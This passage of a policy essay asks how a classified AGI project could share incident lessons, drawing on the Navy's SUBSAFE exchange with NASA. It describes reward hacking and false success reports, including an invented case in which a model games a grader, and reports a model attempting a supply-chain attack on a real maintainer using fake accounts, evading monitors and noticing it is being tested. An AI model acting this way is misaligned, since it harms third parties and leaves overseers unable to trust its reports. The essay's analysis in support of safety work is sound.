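The Navy could explain the ice in *Thresher*'s air lines without giving the submarine's depth, partly because the cause was ordinary physics. Compressed air cools as it expands, and any moisture in it can freeze. The main reactor hazards are also common knowledge. According to NASA's second report on the exchange, NR's principal safety analysis covers many accident scenarios, but in each one the reactor either produces too much power or gets too little cooling. NR takes some of the scenarios from the NRC's guidance for civilian plants. Civilian engineers already know why too much power or too little cooling is dangerous, so NR can discuss these hazards without describing its own reactor cores.

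However, NR has never had to explain a reactor accident of its own, which would be a much harder test. SUBSAFE provides better evidence because *Thresher* was the Navy's own failure, but by 2003 the submarine's design was more than 40 years old. An AGI project would have to describe failures in systems it was still using.

AI failures also tend to be harder to explain without revealing secrets. Suppose a project asks its model to repair a program, and the model deletes the tests that the program keeps failing and reports success. AI researchers call this reward hacking, because the model scores well without doing the task. The project could tell other developers what the model did, which files it could change and how long it took anyone to notice. But to explain why the model did it, the project might have to describe its training data and how it scored the model's answers, which a rival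 would want to know.

Other developers could use the description without the explanation. They could search their own models' work for deleted tests that same day, and stop letting models change tests. Often the project would not know why the model misbehaved, so it would have no secret explanation to hold back. But the lesson would also be less useful, because a developer who doesn't know the cause cannot easily tell whether retraining has removed the tendency to delete tests or taught the model to hide it. By contrast, an engineer who knows that ice blocked a pipe knows that drier air will help.

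The Navy's example therefore supports sharing what a model did and how people responded, but it gives much less support for sharing what caused the behavior or what fixed it.

### Whether a safety lesson helps a rival

When the Navy described SUBSAFE to NASA, the worst NASA could do was ignore it, because NASA was not trying to build submarines. An AGI project would be addressing other AI developers, some of whom would be trying to build AGI first, and anything it published would also reach foreign governments.

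Some methods for making AI behave also make it more capable, which is another obstacle to sharing them. For example, a developer who stops a model from deleting tests gets a model that repairs programs, which is what customers want. The Navy faced a milder version of this problem, since a foreign submarine builder could also use the advice about drier air. But better weld records do not make a submarine faster or quieter, whereas a method for correcting a model's misbehavior could be one of the most valuable things a rival learned.

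One could sort the lessons by whether a developer with no concern for safety would want them. Such a developer would be eager for a training method that stopped its models from cheating, but would have little interest in a rule that let any engineer halt a training run, because halting delays the work. A test for deceptive behavior is harder to sort, since a developer could use it either to find a dangerous model or to make an unreliable one more useful.

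Some safety work is fairly easy to separate from the race. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends research on how countries could verify that others were keeping an agreement to limit AI, for example with controls built into computer chips. She thinks the researchers could work outside the core project with looser security clearances, because their technology would be less sensitive than the models. She also points out that in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a treaty on nuclear explosions, while still competing over nuclear weapons.

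An incident report can also reveal what a system can do. Suppose a project reports that its model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed computer environment used for testing, by finding a previously unknown flaw in the software. Even if the project keeps the flaw secret, its rivals learn that a model can find one, and they may try harder to build one that can too. Reports of submarine failures seldom help rivals in this way. When Sullivan told Congress about *Thresher*'s bad pipe joints, rivals learned nothing about what American submarines could do.

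### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about a dangerous discovery. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public.

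The companies also recommended moving to the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the federal standards agency. These standards are designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics, and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies will switch their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as they had planned.

The researchers reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and did not name any affected algorithm. A bank can follow their advice without learning how to exploit the weaknesses.

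The warning may also have helped rivals, because every capable laboratory now knows that there are weaknesses to find. The companies evidently expected others to find them anyway. They noted that other countries have laboratories too, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more plausible that others would as well.

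The lack of detail also caused confusion. On December 2, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement that day with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting statements unsettled markets for a week. Even after the joint statement, bitcoin owners could not tell whether the weaknesses affected elliptic-curve mathematics, which protects their transactions. By contrast, NASA and the Navy had months to agree on a single description of the facts, and both signed it.

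The case shows that AI developers can give a useful warning while keeping the method secret, at least when a good remedy already exists. Most problems with AI behavior have no remedy as ready as a published standard. The companies were describing a flaw in widely used mathematics, so neither had to admit that its model had misbehaved or its staff had made a mistake. Their openness is therefore weak evidence of how candid a government project would be about its own failures.

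### Whether outsiders face the same hazards

O'Keefe saw many similarities between operating submarines and flying people in space, according to SpaceNews, although a submarine and a space shuttle share little hardware. NR has learned from other organizations too. In 2003, the year after workers found the damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse, NASA listed corrosion of civilian reactor lids among the subjects NR briefed its headquarters staff on.

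AI developers resemble each other much more than the Navy resembles NASA. They train similar kinds of models on similar chips, and the cryptography discoveries show that two developers can independently run into the same kind of problem. A lesson from one developer should therefore often apply to another, so this premise looks stronger for AI than it was for the Navy.

The main objection is that reactors are a mature technology and AI is not. By 2003, NR had operated 500 reactor cores and had long worked with the same small group of contractors and suppliers. When a crew reported a departure from normal conditions, everyone knew what normal was. An AGI project would have no comparable experience with its newest model, which might differ from the previous one in ways nobody had yet measured. Lessons from the old model could be useless or even misleading for the new one.

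This objection is much stronger for technical lessons than for organizational ones. A fix that works on one model may fail on the next, but a manager can ignore an engineer's warning about any model. If the project were well ahead of everyone else, outsiders might not face its hazards for another year. That would give them time to prepare, if someone kept the warning and remembered it when it became relevant.

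It is also unclear which outsiders would receive the lessons. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the US government taking direct control of AGI development, perhaps through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The government could in effect stop other American developers from training the most advanced models by taking most of the necessary computing power, although experts dispute whether the law would allow this. Many of the people best able to use the project's lessons might then already work for it. The remaining audience would be allied governments, companies running smaller models and foreign rivals. Domestic sharing would matter much more if private companies kept building advanced models alongside the government.

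### The debate over high-reliability practices

Most of the lessons the Navy passed on were about how to run an organization, and AI researchers disagree about how much such practices can help with AI. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues for them in his essay *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019). He draws on research into high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology with very few serious errors. Their staff report every mistake, and their managers treat an absence of near misses as a sign that people aren't looking hard enough. These organizations also look for more than one explanation of an odd event, practice improvising, and let anyone halt operations.

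Dietterich became interested in these organizations after reading about USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with an automated defense system called Aegis. In 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, killing everyone aboard. The Navy then overhauled its training for Aegis crews and adopted many high-reliability practices.

He concludes that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales, for example, used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but 2,451 of the alarms, about 91 percent, were false. A police force could handle this safely if someone checked every alarm before officers acted on it. But an officer who got the same alarm from a body camera while facing someone believed to be armed would have no time to check.

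Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more doubtful in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticized AI safety researchers for rejecting best practices from other fields and urged them to write detailed specifications.

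Byrnes explains that in high-reliability engineering, engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They run tests that produce a lot of data and compare the results with their predictions. Even when a device passes, this comparison can show that the engineers have misunderstood something.

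Byrnes thinks developers are nowhere near being able to do this for AGI. He imagines an AGI that sets out to build a company as Jeff Bezos built Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed yet. A long list of prohibitions would not solve the problem either, because a capable system could find loopholes in it. If developers could make the system follow the spirit of the list, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough.

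Yet Byrnes also thinks developers need this kind of engineering. The solar sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and it did, because the engineers understood it so well. AGI systems would likewise have to behave well the first time they could seize power permanently. Byrnes wants developers to understand an AGI's motives similarly deeply, but he says he does not know how to achieve that.

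Readers of the essay raised several objections. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their models' behavior and expand them as the models improve. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes replied that a car could be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. A reader with experience of large computer systems proposed having many AIs check each other, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. This could help, but copies of the same model may share a fault and fail together.

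The most practical suggestion came from a reader who recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer. In her approach, engineers specify the outcomes they must prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, without having to specify everything the system should do. An AGI project could decide, for example, that no model may copy itself to an outside computer, and then look for every combination of access and permissions that would make this possible. Byrnes could still object that nobody can list every route open to a system more capable than its designers.

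Dietterich and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, because Dietterich mainly discusses organizations and Byrnes discusses engineering. Even if a project doesn't understand how its models work internally, it can require written dissents and protect people who report mistakes. NR and SUBSAFE described these practices more fully than their others.

Byrnes's argument is a stronger objection to copying SUBSAFE's rules on evidence. A signed test record can show that a weld meets its requirement, but nobody knows how to write a comparable requirement for a model's motives. A project that copied the signatures and audits might produce impressive files that gave little evidence about those motives. Some people in AI safety also worry that practices borrowed from aviation or medicine will turn into rituals, and that staff will get used to ignoring them. NR's officials similarly warned that its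 lessons might not transfer.

### Whether the project would want to share

The Navy could benefit from working with NASA and risked little by doing so. NASA announced in December 2003 that it and NAVSEA had signed their planned agreement to take part in each other's engineering investigations (NASA, 2003). NR's contractors also had little commercial reason to withhold lessons from each other. In 2003 NR's two laboratories did no outside work, and its three main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses.

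An AGI project would probably be in a race. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a US government project would aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries. Leaders who believed a rival was close behind would be reluctant to share anything, and they might be wrong about how close the rival was. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress.

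Sharing with other developers is easy to overlook, and her own proposals leave it out. She recommends seven safety features, including emergency pauses and a board of technical experts that could stop the project from training a new model or using it internally. She cites the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the NRC as examples of how to appoint such experts. But her board's decisions would bind the project, whereas the Department of Energy can reject the nuclear safety board's recommendations.

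Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. These reports could contain many of the lessons that other developers need, but Hastings-Woodhouse proposes no channel for passing them on. She does describe two ways for safety information to leave the project. An inspector general could report to Congress and publish a version of the report with the secrets removed. And if the project paused because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the United States should tell China, ideally with evidence of the dangerous capability that China could verify.

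A rival's accident would matter more in AI than in submarines. When a foreign submarine sinks, most of the victims are usually its own crew, but a foreign developer that lost control of an AGI could harm people everywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that sharing a lesson lowers the chance of a catastrophe abroad by 0.1 percentage points, and that the catastrophe would cost the United States $10 trillion. Sharing the lesson is worth $10 billion to the United States alone, and the government should share it unless it expects to lose more than that by helping its rivals. Nobody can estimate these figures well, but a project that considered only its lead would ignore a large benefit of sharing.

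The officials running the project might still prefer not to share. The whole country would benefit from sharing, but the officials would face the embarrassment, the questions from Congress and perhaps an order to stop. NR had less to fear because it was mostly explaining a success. Sullivan did discuss failures, but the most recent serious lapse he described was about 15 years old, and the Navy had already dealt with it.

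AI developers already have many incidents to describe, many of them recent, so the Navy's example gives little reason to expect a project to volunteer its worst ones. Congress could legally require the project to share its lessons and have the inspector general check that it complied. The project could also trade lessons with private companies, whose models have many more users and so run into problems that a secret project might never see. The agreement between NASA and NAVSEA to join each other's investigations is a useful precedent, although the two agencies were not competing.

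### Whether recipients could act in time

The Navy case offers the least support for this premise. The report on SUBSAFE reached O'Keefe too late to help *Columbia*, and it might not have been enough even if it had arrived earlier, since, as Boehlert pointed out, NASA had heard similar advice before.

The Navy could expect its lessons to stay relevant for a long time because a submarine serves for decades, but AI changes within months. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a model the company had released months earlier scored 2 percent. NASA and the Navy took 11 months from their first meeting to the public report on NR, including a pause of about ten weeks after *Columbia*. If an AGI project took that long to clear a technical lesson for release, other developers might already have replaced the kind of model the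 lesson described.

Changing an organization's culture takes even longer. Genesis Health System, which runs hospitals in Iowa, adopted high-reliability practices and reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. That result may overstate the improvement, since it depends on how the hospitals defined and counted the events. Hospitals also have an advantage over AI developers, because staff often find out quickly when they have harmed a patient. An AI company that began a similar effort today might build the systems it was worried about before the effort was complete.

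But developers can apply some lessons without changing their culture. If they learn that models have been deleting tests, they can block deletions within hours, while retraining a model may take weeks or months. A project that wanted to help others quickly could therefore start by recommending changes to access and monitoring, even before it understood the cause of the problem.

In 1959 the government set up a system called CRITIC to carry critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. Within a year, the time to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for warning leaders about dangerous AI capabilities inside the project. The government could extend it to outside developers, sending a short warning first and a fuller report later, as Portsmouth Naval Shipyard did for other yards. Officials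 would have to agree beforehand on which kinds of facts a warning could include, because a full classification review could take longer than the emergency.

The recipients would also need people who could respond. NR could use the news from Davis-Besse because it already had engineers who followed problems at civilian plants as part of their job. The cryptography announcement shows how long a response can take even for well-informed companies. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the weaknesses, had large engineering staffs and could move to existing standards, but they still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish, although their most critical systems will switch earlier. A hospital or small bank that first heard of the problem in December 2026 will probably take longer. Because the companies have not said exactly when they discovered the weaknesses, outsiders cannot tell how much of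 the time available for repairs had already passed.

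## What an incident report from a classified AGI project could say

The example below shows how much a secret project could include in an incident report, though its staff would be tempted to leave out the dates and the cause. The project, the incident and all the figures are invented.

### An invented incident

The project trains its model on programming tasks by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader normally runs a set of tests on the finished program. On March 2, an engineer changes the grader so that slow tests will not hold up training. If the tests do not finish within a time limit, the grader now gives full marks if the model claims in its written report that the program works.

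The engineer expects this to happen rarely. But the model can now earn full marks without fixing anything if its program runs slowly and it reports success. Training reinforces both behaviors. Of the successes the grader records, 5 percent are false by March 9 and 24 percent by the third week.

Someone nearly catches the fault on March 9. The engineer in charge of the test machines notices that they are much busier than usual and asks why. A colleague answers that the tasks have become harder, and nobody looks further. On March 23, another engineer reads 50 of the recorded successes and finds that 11 are false. The project stops training that afternoon and goes back to a copy of the model saved on March 1. By then, staff have spent a week using a newer copy to write the project's own software, and that copy has made 340 changes to the code.

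There was also a warning in January, when a different team's grader gave full marks for empty files. That team noticed within two hours, before any training had used the scores, and fixed the grader without telling anyone else.

### Four versions of the report

Staff would first write the version for the project itself. It would contain the grader's code before and after the change, the tasks, the scoring formula and a list of the 340 software changes. Staff could use it to repair the grader, retrain the model and recheck the software. A rival who stole it would have a good part of the project's training method, so it should not leave the building. Even this version would omit anything people did not write down or preferred not to mention. The colleague who explained away the busy machines would have little reason to mention having done so, unless managers had promised, as they did at Portsmouth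 Naval Shipyard, not to use an inquiry to discipline anyone.

Safety staff with security clearances at other developers need much less. Their version could read:

> When tests ran past a time limit, our grader accepted the model's report that its program worked. The model learned to write slow programs and report that they worked. False successes rose from 5 percent of recorded successes after one week to 24 percent in the third week. We misread the first sign, which was heavier use of the test machines. An engineer found the fault by reading 50 recorded successes.

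Another developer could act on this the same day. Its staff could give each of their graders 100 broken programs with reports claiming success, and make some of the tests run past the limit. A sound grader would pass none of them. They could also calculate how many recorded successes someone would have had to read by hand to catch the problem. If 5 percent are false, reading 20 at random gives a 64 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reading another 20 the next day raises the chance to 87 percent. A small daily sample would probably have ended the incident almost two weeks earlier.

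A rival would learn from this version that the project trains its model on programming tasks with automatic graders, which is common practice. Counts would reveal more than percentages. Suppose another document included the fact that the grader had recorded 1.2 million false successes in the third week. Anyone who also knew the 24 percent figure could calculate that the grader had recorded five million successes in all, and use that to estimate how much computing power the project was using. The project should therefore release only the percentages.

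Anthropic published a percentage of this kind in 2026, when it disclosed that a technical error had given the code that scores its Mythos Preview model access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes. This matters because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. The figure shows other developers how widespread the error was without revealing Anthropic's scoring method.

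The cleared staff lose the ability to check the repair, because they have neither the scoring formula nor the model.

Allied governments need different facts. Suppose Britain uses the project's model under an agreement between the two governments. The British version of the report would identify the faulty copies, when Britain received them and the kinds of work to recheck. A British agency could then withdraw its copy and redo any analysis that had relied on it. This version would say less about the grader than the one for developers, but it would do more damage if an adversary obtained it, because it could reveal which agencies depended on the model and in which weeks their work was unreliable. Britain would have to trust the project's assurance that the next copy was sound, unless its own experts could test it.

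The public version could be three sentences long:

> For three weeks in March, a fault in training rewarded one of our models for reporting success on tasks it had failed. When a test took too long, a grading program accepted the model's own report. We have gone back to an earlier copy of the model and are rechecking work that the faulty copy did for us.

The second sentence gives away no secret. Replacing it with something about "a technical issue in an automated process", as a security officer might want, would remove the only part that a small developer without clearances could use. Members of Congress could ask who was rechecking the work and how much of it there was. A rival would learn that the project had lost about three weeks of training, and might speed up its own work in response. Readers would lose the percentages and both missed warnings, so they could not judge whether the staff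 had been careless or unlucky.

### Who drafts, who signs and who advises

In the NASA exchange, NASA's visiting team drafted the account. Both sides signed to confirm the facts, but only NASA's team signed the recommendations. An AGI project could use much the same procedure for the developers' version. Two or three cleared safety staff from other companies would interview the engineers, read the grader's records and write the draft. The engineer who maintains the grader and the head of the project's inquiry would check it, and both sides would sign. The visitors would then write the recommendations on their own, since they know what their companies could use.

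But unlike NASA's team, these visitors would work for companies that might want to copy what they saw. A government testing body could send the drafters instead, so that nobody who had read the code worked for a competitor. Its staff would probably have less experience training very large models and might miss something a company engineer would spot, such as the significance of the busy machines.

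The procedure also needs a signature from someone outside both groups, which the Navy and NASA did without. The signer's main job would be to state what the project had cut. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has published a statement of this kind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It adds that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the invented case, the signer might write that the project had removed three passages on training methods and one that identified a user, and that none of the four concerned how long staff took to notice the fault. Readers would still have to trust the signer, but they would know what kind of information was missing.

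A signer needs enough access to write this. For a separate inquiry into other incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period in question, and it allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it.

Under NR's low reporting threshold, the team with the empty files would have had to report its fault in January, and the staff who ran the other grader could have checked theirs before March. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends setting thresholds for reporting dangerous capabilities well below those for halting work. For graders, the reporting threshold could be a single failed task that received full marks.

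Each version of the report, except perhaps the public one, should list related near misses and what stopped them. An alert team stopped the fault in January, but nobody stopped it on March 9, although someone had seen the evidence. If a project counted both only as near misses, it could not tell whether its safeguards were working.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns instead of just recording them, and a surrogate who can speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. Such a channel would help when managers dismiss an engineer's warning. It would have helped less on March 9, when the engineer had only a question and got a plausible answer.

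### Days instead of months

The biggest change to the Navy's procedure would have to be making it faster. NASA and the Navy took 11 months to produce two reports, while the invented model developed an unwanted behavior in three weeks. The project could use Portsmouth's timetable, issuing a warning within 24 hours and a signed statement of the facts within 10 days. An explanation of the causes could follow when it was ready.

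Security officers could make a one-day warning possible by approving a form in advance. It would have blanks for the type of fault, when it began, how staff found it, whether anyone outside the project had used the model, and one thing to check immediately. The last blank departs from the Navy's practice of leaving advice to others, but recipients should not have to wait 10 days to learn where to look. In this case, the entry would be "Find out what your graders do when a test gives no result."

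Someone also has to send the form. As of 1979, any official could write a message in CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. At the AGI project, any engineer could fill in the form, and a duty officer would have an hour to send it or explain in writing why not.

Quick reports are more likely to be incomplete. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. To publish quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some transcripts it should have covered. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth incident,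 from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. It published these figures on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic was still right to publish in July, because other companies could then check their own test systems for stray internet connections almost six weeks before the fuller account appeared. But corrections to a quick report need to be visible. Anthropic (2026) put a dated list of changes at the front of an April risk report. Three days after the report's date, it used the list to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader who had relied on the first version could see what to reconsider. Each version of the invented report should have a list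 like this, and the project should send corrections to everyone who received the original.

### A real report on a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported an incident in one of its own tests. It had given several models a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the developers' safety filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

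AISI discovered the activity on July 28, stopped it within about an hour and published its first account on August 4. It published much faster than NASA and the Navy did, and close to the 10 days proposed above. However, AISI could hardly have kept the activity secret, because the model had posted messages on a public website. Nobody outside a classified project will see a model's false reports of success.

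The first account was useful mainly because AISI described the conditions that had allowed the behavior. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explained that the institute had left internet access on so that models could download tools, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In some runs, it had also set up the task incorrectly, so the model saw no permitted way to finish. Anyone running similar tests could check for these three weaknesses the same day. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, which gives other testers a reason to review their own old decisions without revealing any secrets.

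The figures were more useful broken down by model, because someone who saw only the total would badly underestimate the problem with Mythos 5. Models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 percent, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of 44. The short entry in a public register, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, gives the number of actions and the models involved, which is enough to show that something happened but not to prevent it from happening again.

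AISI also searched its records for earlier cases. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time of the first account, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) is a summary for general readers. The experiments are in a technical paper by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

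During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. The researchers wanted to know whether better information would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

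Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. But when they only asked the model about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and against the rules.

Developers can use this result without knowing how Anthropic trained the model. They should not assume that a model that correctly answers a question about an action will refrain from it, and they should be wary of monitors that rely on a model's own explanation. In one of its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's reasoning made the behavior look legitimate. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated.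 A common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. A developer could search its own transcripts for the same arguments.

The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises and recorded how far each model went, from looking into an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60 percent of runs. The exercises also counted near misses, and the reasons for stopping were as informative as the totals. Mythos 5 mostly stopped short because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so those near misses could become attacks once the obstacles were gone. Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside the rules.

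AISI had already turned a lesson from one developer's model into a test of another's. It ran this kind of test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release and published the results on September 28, two months after the incident, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The model tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs. In 89 percent of them, it also concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

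AISI and Anthropic handled confidential material much as the invented project would. A few researchers at each organization could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. The public got short excerpts with brackets in place of names. These redactions removed little of value, because another developer can learn from the case without the maintainer's name. In the invented incident, the secret scoring formula is part of the cause, so redacting it would remove more useful information.

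The cause is also the weakest part of AISI's account. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, but they lacked the training information to test this. Anthropic did its own analysis and disagrees with AISI about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often realize they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out the second, because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

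The disagreement is a good reason to change the Navy's procedure again, so that both sides sign one account of the facts but publish separate explanations of the cause. If AISI and Anthropic had needed to agree on every word, they might have left the dispute out, and other developers might have assumed that better training had solved the problem. At a classified project, only the staff would normally see the training records. The outside signer would need to see them too in order to dispute the project's explanation.
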